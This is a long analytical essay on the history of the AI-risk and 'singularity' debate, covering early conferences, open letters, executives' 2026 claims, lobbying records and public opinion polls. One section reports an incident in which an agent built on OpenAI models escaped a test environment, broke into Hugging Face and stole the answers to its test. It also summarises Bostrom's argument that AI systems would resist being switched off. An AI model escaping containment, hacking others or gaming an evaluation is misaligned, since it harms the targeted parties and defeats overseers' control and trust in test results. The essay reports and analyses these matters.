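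The computer scientist John Holland doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as computer chips, and thought a lizard's everyday problems were much harder than chess. He still wanted official bodies to regulate the technology and discuss its dangers, to prevent a mistake too big to undo.

Kurzweil replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), which called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed nuclear arms control since 1957. His essay did not lead to a body comparable to Pugwash.

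### The Singularity Summits

In 2000, Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. About 600 people attended the second one, Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets*. More than 800 attended the fourth, in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Thiel had by then given the institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes (2009).

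The talks listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* covered risk from the start. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Yudkowsky presented his three schools of thought in 2007, and Chalmers spoke in 2009, the year before he published his argument. Among the critics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be "a period, not an event", and the science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil. The summits also included talks on personal genomics, life extension and a mouse that regenerates its tissue.

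The Singularity Summits had drawbacks as a way to spread a warning. The people who paid $498 for a weekend there were mostly interested in the singularity already, and a safety argument is easier to dismiss when it is presented alongside talks about immortality. The Summits were more useful as a meeting place. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and found an early investor in Thiel. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, both spoke in 2011. In 2014 they helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised most of the open letters described below.

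In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Despite the mocking title of his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor explained that most of the contributors had taken no public position for or against what he called "singularity dogma". They included neuroscientists who study consciousness and an economist, Robin Hanson. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, told the magazine that he did not expect a singularity. The report did not lead to an institute or fund, but it brought the idea to a large professional readership, including engineers who would not have attended a conference on it. It also let specialists test parts of the idea, such as whether anyone understood the brain well enough to copy it.

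### What the sceptics at Asilomar recommended

The AI profession's first assessment began the same year. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Oren Etzioni and the philosopher of AI Margaret Boden. The panel's terms of reference, set out in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, covered both the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about AI and whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems.

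The panel's members worked by email and telephone for several months and met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the comparison with the 1975 meeting but warned against taking it too far. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had already halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

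Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They published no vote count, so the number of dissenters is not known outside the panel. They also reported a "shared sense" that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted work on defining "intelligence explosion" and on how likely its different versions are.

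Sceptics had good reason to support this research. A researcher who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 1% and one who puts it at 50% would both benefit from a method of proving that a program will stay within set limits, since it would also catch faults in an autopilot or a hospital system. They would disagree about a moratorium, because its drawbacks would affect everyone immediately, while nearly all of its benefit depends on the danger being real. People can therefore agree on a precaution without agreeing about the risk, provided that the precaution is also useful for something else.

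The panel attached no budget or deadline to its recommendation and made nobody responsible for it. The same subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Some of those challenges were real, such as malware that would learn about individuals over long periods and then act against them, which another subgroup warned about. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". He added that the warnings about AI had come from outside the field and had struck members as alarmist. People such as Vinge and Yudkowsky, who had issued those warnings, were not on the panel.

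*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of doubters' arguments, quotes the sceptical part of the panel's finding but leaves out the next sentence, which recommends research.

The panel did have one durable result, a study of AI's effects on society that Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host in 2014. It would produce a report every five years for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study to the Asilomar meeting and lists loss of control among its topics. Horvitz thought fears of losing control of AI deserved attention "even if they are unwarranted", because research could either show that those outcomes were infeasible or suggest ways to prevent them. The first report, in 2016, found no imminent threat to humankind.

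According to Selman's slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years after the panel met, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. On his account, technical progress influenced them more than argument did.

### The quarrel over legitimacy

Outside AI laboratories, academics were still arguing about whether the singularity was a fit subject for research. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, organised sessions on it at philosophy conferences in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. He and three colleagues then invited advocates and critics to contribute to a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer published in 2013. Its best feature was a short rebuttal after each essay, usually by a known opponent. The editors gave one part of the book to critics, several of whom saw the singularity as a religious idea. They also reprinted the AAAI findings,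 *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with a reply that called better collaboration between people and computers the most important measure for a good outcome.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) described what happened after the book appeared. Hawking, Musk and other famous people voiced alarm about AI, and newspapers illustrated their warnings with pictures of the Terminator. An American think tank called Hawking and Musk luddites and innovation killers. Eden complained that such critics treated the whole subject as illegitimate instead of answering the warnings, and so created the impression that experts disagreed about whether it mattered.

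He blamed much of this on confusion. People used the same word for a future in which machines threaten humanity and for Kurzweil's future, in which enhanced humans overcome disease and ageing, so a critic could refute one and think he had refuted both. Critics also attacked the plots of films. Serious authors worry that machines will be indifferent to people, and hardly any predict that machines will come to hate them. Eden compared this indifference to that of road builders who destroy an anthill without wishing the ants any harm.

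Eden is right about the films, and his distinction between hostile and indifferent machines is useful for following the debate. But he goes too far when he says the impression that experts disagreed about the subject's significance was largely inaccurate. The AAAI panel thought the danger so unlikely that it wanted the public reassured. Eden also reported that none of the participants in his conference sessions thought AI risks should be ignored, but researchers who apply to speak about the singularity are hardly a fair sample of their profession, and Eden was defending a field he had helped create.

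### New words, famous names and money

In announcing his report, Amnon Eden recalled that the singularity had been "(barely) a fringe academic topic" when the book came out. Three years later it was making headlines in magazines and tabloids. One reason is that the people who took the risk most seriously had stopped using the word "singularity."

The Singularity Institute gave up its name partly because of a contract. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). It chose the new name itself, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or partisan, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013). The institute was also changing its work. Its director,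 Luke Muehlhauser, wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that outreach had succeeded "well enough to pivot to research".

Bostrom did more than anyone to establish the new vocabulary. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he set aside the word "singularity" because people used it in many senses and associated it with technological utopia. His argument rests on two claims. First, intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely clever system could have no goal except, in his best-known example, making paperclips. Second, almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve that goal. A superintelligent paperclip maker would therefore compete with people for resources and resist correction, even without malice. The book doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves or dates, so a reader who thought the singularity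 absurd could still take it seriously.

The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and two other scientists had already warned about AI in a newspaper article that May. Hawking's and Musk's support was very effective at getting people to listen, but it was weak evidence that the argument was correct, because neither man was an AI researcher. In a 2016 notice, the Lifeboat Foundation credited the two men with part of a sharp rise in public awareness of the intelligence explosion.

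In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers, company founders and people who had long worried about AI at a meeting in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people, including Hassabis, Musk, Horvitz and Selman, then signed an open letter in support of making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The letter mentioned the AAAI panel as an earlier response to the same concerns, and the attached list of research priorities quoted both the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and its call for work on verification. Sceptics had endorsed the idea of such research in 2009 without funding, and it had now become a research programme.

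Within days, Musk gave $10 million, roughly a hundred times what Forbes had reported Thiel donating. That summer the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, chosen from some 300 applications. Cambridge and its partners received £10 million for a centre on the future of intelligence. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a centre at Berkeley with more than $5 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which by July 2022 had also given MIRI over $14.7 million. A young researcher could now make a career of "AI safety", a term that covered both Bostrom's worries and accidents as minor as a robot knocking over a vase.

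In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar, and published 23 principles, which Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed. One requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. This is the clearest example of company leaders signing a text that repeats Good's condition about control. But the principles did not define "strict", and nobody was responsible for checking whether they were followed.

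### What the pause letter achieved

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute made much greater demands in the next big letter. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to include all the key companies and be open to verification. Companies were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. If the companies refused to pause, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

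Yudkowsky would not sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm that companies were already doing to workers and the public.

No company paused. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk launched an AI company in July, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also said that the letter lacked technical nuance, and nothing suggests that it had changed his plans. No government imposed a moratorium. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, over data protection. The request for shared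 protocols came closest to being met. Four companies formed an industry body for safety practices in July, but they did not give outside experts the power to audit them.

The letter did not achieve what it asked for, as many of its supporters had expected. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories, and many of those who replied did not believe that a pause would happen or have much effect. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction, and a good number wanted to protest against the speed of competition between companies. Musk later said he had not thought anyone would agree and had signed to put his view on record.

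Defenders of the letter judge it by what politicians did. Tegmark said in September 2023 that it had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the summit that Britain was about to hold. He is not a neutral judge, and legislators had another reason to pay attention, because ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever when the letter appeared. But there is some direct evidence for his view, since members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI law cited the letter in April 2023 when they asked for a world summit on AI. The letter probably helped get politicians to take up the subject sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

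The 2015 letter did better by the same test, since its signatories asked for research and got it within months. Their request required no sacrifice from AI companies, while the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to give up a lead over their rivals and had persuaded none of them after six months of argument.

### From extinction to prohibition

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. The statement made the subject more respectable, though it committed its signatories to no action that could be checked. A think tank had mocked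 Hawking and Musk as luddites for their concern about AI, but now the heads of the three leading AI companies had publicly expressed it too. That September the president of the European Commission read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to making a specific demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included many people from outside the circle that had attended the Summits. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the end of the year more than 100,000 people had signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind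 and Anthropic had not.

Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no end date after which it would clearly have failed. Its weak point is the condition for lifting the ban, because it does not specify who would decide that scientists agree. Researchers who cannot settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible might take decades to agree that one would be safe. Supporters may see that delay as a merit. To turn the statement into law, a government would still have to define superintelligence in terms that an inspector could apply to a system before it was finished.

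## What business leaders say and why critics doubt them

Within a year of the call to ban superintelligence, Altman and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had both said that the singularity had begun, and Hassabis had said that humanity was in its "foothills". Critics doubt them mainly because their companies sell AI.

### What the executives meant

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon. He expected an undramatic change, in which people would go on loving their families and swimming in lakes while one marvel after another became routine. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". For safety, he suggested first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold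 too much of it. The first step restates Good's condition about control, which nobody knew how to meet.

In July 2026 Altman went further and told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this gradual version with Kurzweil's, in which machines unmistakably overtake people and progress becomes impossible to predict. The two men expect different experiences but describe much the same curve. Altman's "one smooth curve" looks vertical ahead and flat behind, as every exponential does. If progress grows as e^(gt), it multiplies by e^(10g) in any ten years, whether they start in 1900 or 2026, so nothing in the curve marks a beginning. Kurzweil solved this by choosing a threshold. He picked 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than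 all human intelligence in 2005. Altman gave no threshold, so no measurement could show his date to be wrong.

In January, Elon Musk called the singularity a "point of no return". LaPresse (2026) reported his remarks together with the close of a $20 billion funding round for his AI company, xAI. Weeks later, he said that Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another, showed "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). Musk has a poor record of predicting dates. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, recalled that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, by 2025. When 2025 ended without it, he moved the date to 2026.

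Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made a much smaller claim. In the letter that Stripe (2026) sent investors on 19 August, they dated the singularity from 1 January but distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts". They meant only a large change in long-run trends, such as how many people start companies. Kahn obtained figures showing that the number of companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year. Stripe may have won some of those customers from competitors, but American census data also show a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence of accelerating change, the first of Yudkowsky's three senses, but has very little bearing on an intelligence explosion.

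Hassabis used the word "singularity" to close Google's developer conference in May. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said that he and his colleagues had argued over the line beforehand, and that he took the singularity to mean "the era that we're in". Under that definition, any claim that we are in the singularity would be trivially true.

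Clark made the most careful case, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. His best example, in the text he sent to readers of his newsletter (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), is a test of fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, the model responded firmly that several of the official answers were wrong. The physicists rechecked their calculations, found subtle errors, and raised its score to 49 out of 50. Clark also presented Anthropic's economic modelling, in which American output rises from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, which would take growth of roughly 10% a year. The modelling assumes that AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and that businesses adopt it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor spend most of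 their essay attacking the second assumption.

In *Import AI 480*, Clark later defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. Researchers could test whether this period has begun, for example by counting the AI-written proofs that a computer has verified but no mathematician yet understands.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had defined the term. This was a little unfair to Musk and Hassabis, who had at least tried, and the Collisons and Clark later gave clearer definitions. Going through the usual meanings, Marcus argued that people can still switch AI off and have not merged with it. Of ten tasks he thought an AI as good as the best humans should manage, he counted no more than two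 that existing systems could do. He was writing before the autumn's mathematical proofs, but success in mathematics alone would not satisfy Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. Marcus's objections work well against Musk but do not apply to the Collisons, who never said that people had lost control.

### Four explanations for the talk

The simplest explanation is that the speakers believe what they say. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. Others in the industry have changed jobs in ways consistent with such claims. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start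 a company that aims to automate AI research, and Lilian Weng had left a company she co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. They may be mistaken, and they may get rich, but people rarely change jobs to pursue an idea they don't believe in.

The second explanation is financial. An investor who thinks AI is ordinary software will base the price on likely profits, while one who thinks the singularity has begun may pay far more. Musk spoke as a funding round closed, and Clark spoke about a month before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The Collisons were telling investors about their largest acquisition, and argued that staying private was a "growing advantage" in the singularity. FT Alphaville, a financial blog, drily called the recipients of that letter "locked-in shareholders". Talk of a historic moment also helps recruitment, since ambitious researchers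 want to be where it happens.

In *The death of humanity*, Stephen Messer (2026) applied this suspicion to everyone who warns about AI, writing that the story comes from "people with something to sell". But Messer co-founded an AI company himself and promises readers the most magical period in history, so the same objection would apply to his article.

The third explanation is that companies want to shape regulation. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to suit itself instead of the public. Large companies can do this by supporting rules with fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small competitors. If a compulsory audit costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million pays half. Nolan (2026) reported a related charge in *AI labs have a trust problem*, that companies call their models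 dangerous to argue that only a select few should have them.

The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows why this charge is hard to dismiss. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. One market analyst estimated that the implied value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by $314 billion within about a week, although he based his figure on customers' bets on future listings, not on sales of shares. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that OpenAI had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models and that Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never advocated banning open models as a category. The security argument for limits is real, because nobody can recall a model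 after its release, but limits would also protect the two companies' prices.

The fourth explanation is deflection. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argued that talk of a hypothetical catastrophe turns immediate questions about corporate accountability and workers' rights into abstract puzzles. People debating whether a future machine might kill everyone, he wrote, are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. The debate also lets company leaders pose as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment and little regulation.

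James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English at University College Cork, is right that lawmakers have limited time, but his account of where the story came from is weaker. He traces it to centres of power, yet Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had no power when they told it, and most of the people who signed the 2025 call for a ban run no AI company. One of his own examples also weakens his argument. He objects that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, the same companies he accuses of using the story to escape accountability.

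Critics can make the problem worse when they accept a company's boasts and recast its promises as threats. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for this kind of criticism in a 2021 essay. He objected, for example, to writers who credited social media companies with enormous power over people's behaviour, which is what those companies were telling advertisers. A safety campaigner who cites Altman's podcast as proof that the singularity has begun makes the same mistake. O'Sullivan avoids it because he doesn't accept the boast.

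### Was the Hugging Face attack a stunt?

The same suspicions arose over a real emergency in July 2026. An agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test it was taking. Several engineers at large technology companies told Nolan that their first instinct was to assume the incident was some kind of advertising.

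They could have meant that OpenAI invented the attack or that it exploited a real one, and the evidence for the two claims is very different. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that OpenAI didn't notice the attack for several days and that law enforcement became involved. A hoax would have needed Hugging Face's help, and it would have made OpenAI look unable to control its own products.

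It is much more plausible that OpenAI made the best of a real failure. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company had issued a PR announcement first and an apology second. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, pointed out that saying a model "went rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. OpenAI's staff had instructed the models to pursue advanced attacks and had put them in a test environment with a security hole. Hugging Face later published an in-depth report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Legal concerns may partly explain why OpenAI's account was so short.

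Nolan's most important point was that outsiders could not settle the matter themselves, because AI companies do not have to hand over incident logs or submit to an independent audit. After years of alarming statements, many people assumed that a real alarm was publicity.

### How the executives answer

Hassabis said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he used terms that were "a little bit provocative" partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He said his economist friends were still not taking AI seriously enough. Clark described himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people causing them, and said he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability". Admitting such a conflict of interest is better than hiding it, but does not remove it.

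In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer about SB 53, because a law that applies mainly to the largest companies can hardly shut out the smallest, but it doesn't settle the argument about open-weight models.

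Sacks thinks the warnings lead to too much regulation, while O'Sullivan thinks they lead to too little. They can't both be right about the same company and the same bill, so it makes sense to look at how companies responded to actual bills.

### Costly signals

Economists have a method for judging people who have reason to exaggerate. A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because someone insincere would find it too expensive. Suppose a ten-year guarantee lets a manufacturer charge $100 more for a refrigerator. A manufacturer of reliable refrigerators expects to spend $20 on repairs for each one, and a manufacturer of bad ones expects to spend $300. Only the first gains by offering the guarantee, so buyers can learn something from it. In general, if b is the benefit of being believed, the signal works when

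cost to the sincere < b < cost to the insincere

Expense alone is not enough. If the guarantee cost both manufacturers $50, both would offer it and buyers would learn nothing.

For statements about AI, this suggests asking what the speaker risked by making the statement, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether the speaker later acted in line with it. Announcing the singularity on a podcast fails the first test, because the speaker risks nothing and may gain if the announcement raises the value of their shares. A stock market filing is somewhat better, because American investors can sue over false statements of fact in it, which gives the company a reason to be careful. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*, Anthropic's filing used the term "closed loop" for the way successive generations of its models speed each other up, though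 it would be hard to prove a metaphor false.

Altman announced that OpenAI would delay its own listing, which looks more expensive because it postpones a chance to raise money from the public and makes employees wait longer to sell their shares easily. But a company with no interest in safety might also wait if it expected a better price later, and the bets on OpenAI's value had fallen by around 6% after Kimi K3 appeared. The Collisons also see advantages in staying private that are unrelated to safety. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's reason for waiting. The delay also leaves them with less information, because a listed company must publish accounts and disclose its main risks. A delay tied to a published safety condition would be stronger evidence of concern for safety than a delay alone.

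A company risks little by offering to let outside evaluators in until they find something embarrassing. The offer's value depends on its terms, especially who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish a bad result without permission. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly meets this standard. METR published its estimate of the speed-up, which regulators might well find worrying, but Anthropic had redacted the best evidence for it. Fear of helping competitors is a respectable reason for the redaction, though a company with something to hide would give the same reason.

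Musk gave up little by supporting a slowdown, and his conduct fits poorly with that support. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the 2023 pause letter appeared with his signature. He had no model to pause, so a pause would have done him little harm, and it would have held back the companies he needed to catch. In November 2026 he endorsed a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that self-improving systems could outpace people's ability to steer them. That took only a few words, so a better test would be whether xAI limits its own work on such systems while its competitors carry on.

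### The lobbying record

Lobbying is useful evidence of how companies act because a company lobbying on a bill has to take a position on specific duties. The record is hard to verify in full because American lobbyists must report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they were on. Much of what outsiders know comes from letters that companies published and documents that journalists obtained.

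OpenAI's record is the least consistent. In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. A month later *Time* published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI law. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train, and argued that Congress should handle the matter. A person can favour regulation and still oppose a bad bill, and the argument for national rules over a patchwork of state laws is a serious one. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.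 A licence is a form of government approval, so he came close to reversing his 2023 position.

Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified support, but this was more than OpenAI offered. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. After California's legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk also backed SB 1047, although it would have covered his company xAI, and this is the best evidence in his favour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The following year, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill.

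Political spending supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has donated his own money, not the company's, to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation and claims to have raised $125 million. Anthropic has twice given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety, on terms that rule out backing candidates. Nolan reported in July that the political committees linked to that group had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.003% of the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking, and the gifts probably did more harm to its relations with the White House than to its finances.

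### When both motives recommend the same words

The test cannot easily distinguish executives who truly believe that superintelligence is near, and that a careless competitor might build it first, from those who care only about money. Both will act in much the same way, raising as much money as possible, hiring the best researchers and asking for rules that bind everyone.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much an executive's statement reveals about sincerity. Suppose an observer starts by thinking an executive equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere executives and 90% of insincere ones would say that the singularity has begun, hearing the claim leaves the odds at one to one. If half of the sincere ones but only a tenth of the insincere ones would accept a painful audit, acceptance moves the odds to five to one, or about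 an 83% chance of sincerity. These percentages are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones, so the rule can show which evidence deserves more weight but not whether a particular executive is sincere.

Failing the test does not prove bad faith either. A frightened executive might refuse to slow down alone because a competitor would take the lead, which is how Vinge expected everyone to reason. Since it is easy to believe something that makes one rich, many people probably hold both motives and could not say which came first.

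Sincerity is also separate from accuracy. Good sincerely predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and none was built. The singularity might have begun even if Altman is completely cynical. Whether it has must be judged from METR's measurements and the mathematicians' backlog of unread proofs.

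## What the debate does to public opinion

Most people learn about the singularity from headlines, executives, friends and their own use of chatbots, rather than by reading METR's estimates or checking machine-written proofs. Pollsters rarely ask about the singularity by name. They usually ask whether AI is developing too fast, might escape human control or will take people's jobs.

### Hearing, worrying and ranking

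People who have heard of a risk don't necessarily worry about it, or rank it above any other concern if they do. Three surveys of Americans from the spring of 2023, around the time of the pause letter, show how much these distinctions matter.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on existential risks, asked people to name events that could wipe out humanity within a century. About 12% named AI, up from 7% four months earlier. Reuters and Ipsos asked directly whether AI could threaten humanity's future, and 61% agreed. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked people to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

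A campaigner could accurately quote the 61% and a sceptic the 4%. The open question measures whether people think of a danger unprompted. The direct question mostly measures whether they find the danger plausible once somebody has mentioned it, and they give up nothing by agreeing. The list makes people choose, as an election does, but it leaves out prices, health care and the other issues that affect how people vote. Most of the figures that made headlines in 2026 came from direct questions.

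### What Americans said in 2026

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September for a poll with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

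Hardly anyone would say that AI should escape human control, and the phrase can apply to a rogue superintelligence or to a computer that rejects loan applications. The high figure is still informative, because respondents did not call everything important. Democrats and Republicans also agreed more about human control than about the speed of AI development. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize human control, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

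This worry may not affect many votes. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the parties has little reason to choose between them on that basis.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, asked about something closer to Good's concern. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also worried that AI might take jobs, but they were optimistic about scientific advances, and they wanted to slow development, not stop it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, described a similar mixture in October. The answers of more than 7,300 adults put overall feeling about AI at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is slightly negative. They expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs.

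Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans for a study published in June, using a method closer to a ranking. Respondents marked which of twenty possible harms worried them. Job losses came first at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 noted in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) that people feared misuse by criminals, terrorists or those who run surveillance far more often than AI acting on its own. Only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they had built, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent that result.

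This is hard to reconcile with the CBS poll, in which most people worried about AI acting on its own. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, since an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July. The surveys' different methods could also explain the gap. Someone shown twenty dangers may mark the familiar ones and skip a strange one, but would say they worry about it if a pollster asked about it separately.

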